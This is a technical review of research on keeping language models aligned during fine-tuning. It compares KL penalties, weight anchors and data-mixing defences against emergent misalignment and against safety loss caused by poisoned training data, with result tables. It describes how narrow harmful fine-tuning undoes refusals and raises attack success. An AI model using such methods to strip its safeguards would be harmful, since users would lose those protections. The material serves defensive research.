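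Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad data. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusals because the bad behaviour spreads to many prompts and subjects far from the training data. It calls the reason for this spread an open question.

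Measurements of emergent misalignment can be unreliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. After matching the lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Five defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared a KL penalty with four other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 5,400 examples of either insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the fine-tuned models 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A second model scored the answers, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment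 counted as misaligned.

The KL penalty used the training examples themselves, with λ = 0.1. The other defences were:

- penalising the squared change in the model's internal activations;
- adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it;
- telling the model during training that it is a malicious assistant;
- mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen either at random or because misaligned models found the answers much less likely than an aligned model did.

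These are averages over the four subjects, as percentages of answers:

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Activation distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Malicious-assistant prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random instruction data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
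| Selected instruction data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed 92% of the broad misalignment and produced the most coherent answers, but it also removed 46% of the misalignment in the trained subject. Kaczér and colleagues consider that a drawback, because a defence should let a customer teach a model an unusual narrow behaviour. They judged the selected instruction data best overall.

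In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, broad misalignment was 30.3% with plain SFT, 4.5% with the selected data and 2.8% with the KL penalty. But misalignment in the trained subject was also lower with the KL penalty than with the selected data (18.7% against 40.7%). Each figure comes from one training run per subject, so the small differences between the best methods may not be reliable.

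Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty hinders learning on harmless tasks. In one task, they changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Plain SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, where it had been before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the model trained with the penalty reached 48%, compared with 37% for plain SFT.

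This complete failure is surprising because a KL penalty averaged over tokens is weak at λ = 0.1. Even with a reverse KL, the optimal model would raise a demonstrated token's probability from one in a million to about 0.69. The paper's formula doesn't specify the direction of the KL or whether it is averaged over tokens, so the penalty may have been much stronger than its coefficient suggests. Alternatively, the penalised model may have needed more training.

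The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after plain SFT and 44.6% with the penalty, and the advantage held when Kaczér and colleagues repeated the runs with other seeds. A model can therefore learn a lot of new material under a KL penalty, but the penalty may keep it from learning a task that contradicts something it already predicts with high confidence.

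### Why the misbehaviour spreads

According to Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, it takes a smaller change to a model's weights to make it misaligned in general than to make it misaligned in one subject, and the general solution is more stable. A KL penalty can suppress the general solution, but the broad misalignment returns after a little more training without the penalty.

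Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with the general solution being easier to reach, although they tested only one narrow training task.

If the general solution really does need a smaller weight change, an L2 anchor could favour the wrong one. Suppose a weight s makes advice worse in every subject, while a weight m affects only medical advice, and more weakly. Let the tendency to give bad advice be s + 0.5m on medical questions and s on all others. The training data require a value of 1 on medical questions, and both weights start at zero:

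| Solution | s | m | Squared distance | Bad advice in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Medical only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The L2 anchor favours the first solution because its squared distance is a fifth as large. A KL penalty on non-medical questions penalises s but not m, so it favours the second. A KL penalty on the medical examples favours neither, since both solutions give the same medical advice.

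The example also suggests why removing the penalty is risky. Even after the model has learned the medical answers, raising their probabilities still lowers the SFT loss. Each further step of plain gradient descent raises s twice as much as m, so bad advice starts to spread to other subjects.

In Kaczér and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty on the training examples reduced misalignment much more on general questions than in the trained subject. One possible reason is that, if the penalty weakens the bad tendency everywhere, the milder failures on general questions are the first to rise above the 30-point scoring threshold. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test an L2 anchor on the weights, so the prediction that it would favour broad misalignment remains untested.

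### Confining a behaviour with a few good examples

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. To preserve its other behaviour, they applied a KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This gave one of the two best trade-offs between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere. The other came from training on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

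Mixing the 300 examples into the training data made general alignment slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned the medical behaviour less well. This resembles the difference between a KL penalty and next-token training on substitute text, where only the KL penalty takes its targets from the reference model. Azarbal and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, which is plausible with so few examples.

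They also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model improved at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. A KL penalty on examples of correcting users about capital cities looked promising, but the results varied widely across six seeds.

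Protection also depended on the subject of the examples. Examples of correcting users kept the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors only if those examples were also about common divisors. So a developer who doesn't know where a bad habit will appear can't rely on a small set of good examples from one subject.

### Protecting the first words of an answer

A refusal usually begins with a few predictable words, such as "I cannot". Qi and colleagues argue that safety training works mostly by changing the probabilities of these opening tokens, so fine-tuning can undo it by changing only a few predictions. They therefore restrained changes to the model's predictions more strongly for the first five tokens of each training answer than for the rest.

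Their method multiplies each token's SFT gradient by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+(p_t/q_t)^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the original safe model give to the demonstrated token. The weight is 1 at the start of training and falls as the token becomes more probable. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in positions two to five, and 0.89 later on.

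They derive this loss from a KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective, but it acts only on demonstrated tokens. It slows their rise without setting a limit, because the weight never reaches zero. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose attack success rate was 1.5% before training:

| Training data | Attack success, plain SFT (%) | Attack success, constrained (%) | Task score, plain SFT | Task score, constrained |
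|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On two of the three ordinary tasks, the method prevented most of the damage and reduced performance only slightly. In mathematics, it prevented a small loss of safety but removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning.

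Qi and colleagues' constraint did less well in later tests on newer models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics mixed with 10% harmful examples. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 94.5% after plain SFT and 80.0% with the constraint. The constraint also left mathematics accuracy at 56.0%, slightly below its starting level, while plain SFT raised it to 81.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 87.0% after plain SFT and 78.5% with the constraint.

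Wang, Shi and colleagues selected tokens by identity instead of position. They compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its pretrained version and picked the 50 tokens whose probabilities had risen most in answers to harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the logits of these tokens by 5 in the pretrained model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

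They then built a KL penalty on those tokens in stages. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to classify news articles with 10% harmful examples mixed in:

| Penalty | Task accuracy (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| KL on the 50 tokens | 88.5 | 69.0 |
| More weight on the most important of them | 89.2 | 51.5 |
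| Reference predictions partly made without the request | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| The same, fading after the opening tokens | 89.1 | 13.5 |

Restricting the KL penalty to the small set of tokens that the paper emphasises lowered attack success by only 4 points. The largest improvement came from hiding the harmful request from the reference model. With an ordinary KL penalty, the reference model sees both the harmful request and the start of an answer that complies with it. Even a safe model may then predict further compliance, so matching its predictions does little to restore a refusal. Hiding the request makes the reference model less likely to predict compliance.

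These tests are about poisoned data. When the news articles contained no harmful examples, plain SFT raised attack success only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so a penalty had almost nothing to prevent.

### Squared-distance penalties for safety

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, tested a close relative of the L2 anchor. Their method alternates between 100 steps on safety examples and 900 steps on the user's data. During each phase it adds

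$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w-w_{\text{last}}\|^2$$

to the loss, where w stands for the current weights and $w_{\text{last}}$ for the weights at the end of the previous phase. This is called a proximal term. Unlike an ordinary L2 anchor, it pulls towards a point that moves during training.

They trained LoRA adapters on a Llama-2-7B model that they had already made safer. The user's data were 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, with between 0% and 30% harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the share of answers to malicious instructions that a moderation model flagged. These are averages over the five mixtures:

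| Method | Harmful score (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 48.3 | 95.3 |
| Alternating data only | 46.1 | 95.2 |
| Proximal term only | 32.5 | 87.0 |
| Both | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| EWC | 42.9 | 18.2 |

The run with only the proximal term, which is the closest to a plain L2 anchor, had the lowest harmful score but lost 8 points of task accuracy. Combining the term with safety examples recovered almost all the accuracy but raised the harmful score somewhat. In a separate sweep of the combined method, raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 40.9% to 36.3% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. The table shows the proximal term alone at only one strength, so a weaker anchor might have had a better trade-off.

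EWC's accuracy of 18.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the model must often have failed to give either valid answer. The coefficient was probably much too high, which makes this result weak evidence against EWC in general.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treated the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and compared several remedies on three tasks and three model families. All of them lowered attack success relative to plain SFT. The best was dark experience replay, which stores the safe model's logits on harmful requests and penalises the squared difference between them and the tuned model's. This is similar to a KL penalty on safety text, except that it also penalises adding the same number to every logit, which changes no probability. EWC did less well, as did a method that matched hidden activations on the user's own data.

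Weight distance may also be a poor guide to safety because the damage is uneven. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five training steps, and argues that the damage does not scale with the average curvature across the weights.

### How far fine-tuned models move

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* measured how safety changes with KL distance. The researchers gave a Mistral model safety training, then fine-tuned it in 48 ways on general instructions or school mathematics. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, trained for one or two passes, and used either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Most of the tuned models ended at a KL distance of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token from the starting model.

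Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the distance grew. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats, so models beyond that distance were of little use. Safety had already declined at smaller distances, so staying within the normal range for fine-tuning does not guarantee safety. In a related test on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones lost less.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found a similar pattern when they varied the training data. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen at random or by the size of the gradient each example produced:

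| Model | Examples chosen | KL from the safe model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | medium gradients | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | large gradients | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | medium gradients | 0.06 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | random | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | large gradients | 0.14 | 15.1 |

Within each model, more drift was associated with less safety. But the Llama model at 0.14 nats was much less safe than the Qwen model at 0.17, so an amount of drift that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *DataShield* (2026) measured KL on harmful requests and also found very little drift after training on harmless examples that did little damage to safety.

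### Limits of an anchor

An anchor preserves the reference model's unwanted behaviour as well as its safe behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues say they assume the original model is aligned. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model that continued training on safety data alone still had a harmful score of about 34%, so even a perfect anchor to that model would have left about a third of the answers harmful.

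Anchors can also block changes that a developer wants. If a model refuses too many harmless medical questions, a KL penalty measured on those refusals will help preserve the refusals.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss while getting much worse on a small share of prompts. If the loss on the correct refusal rises by 5 nats for 10 out of 1,000 harmful requests and stays the same for the rest, the average rises by only 0.05 nats, but each of those 10 refusals becomes about 150 times less likely.

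An anchor protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses one. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add the penalty to every customer's run, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* therefore moves the protection to an earlier stage. During safety training, its method aims for a high reward even from the lowest-reward model within a chosen KL distance, so that later fine-tuning does less damage. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, its models kept more of their safety than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. A version that prepared the model for small changes in its weights instead of its predictions also helped, but less.
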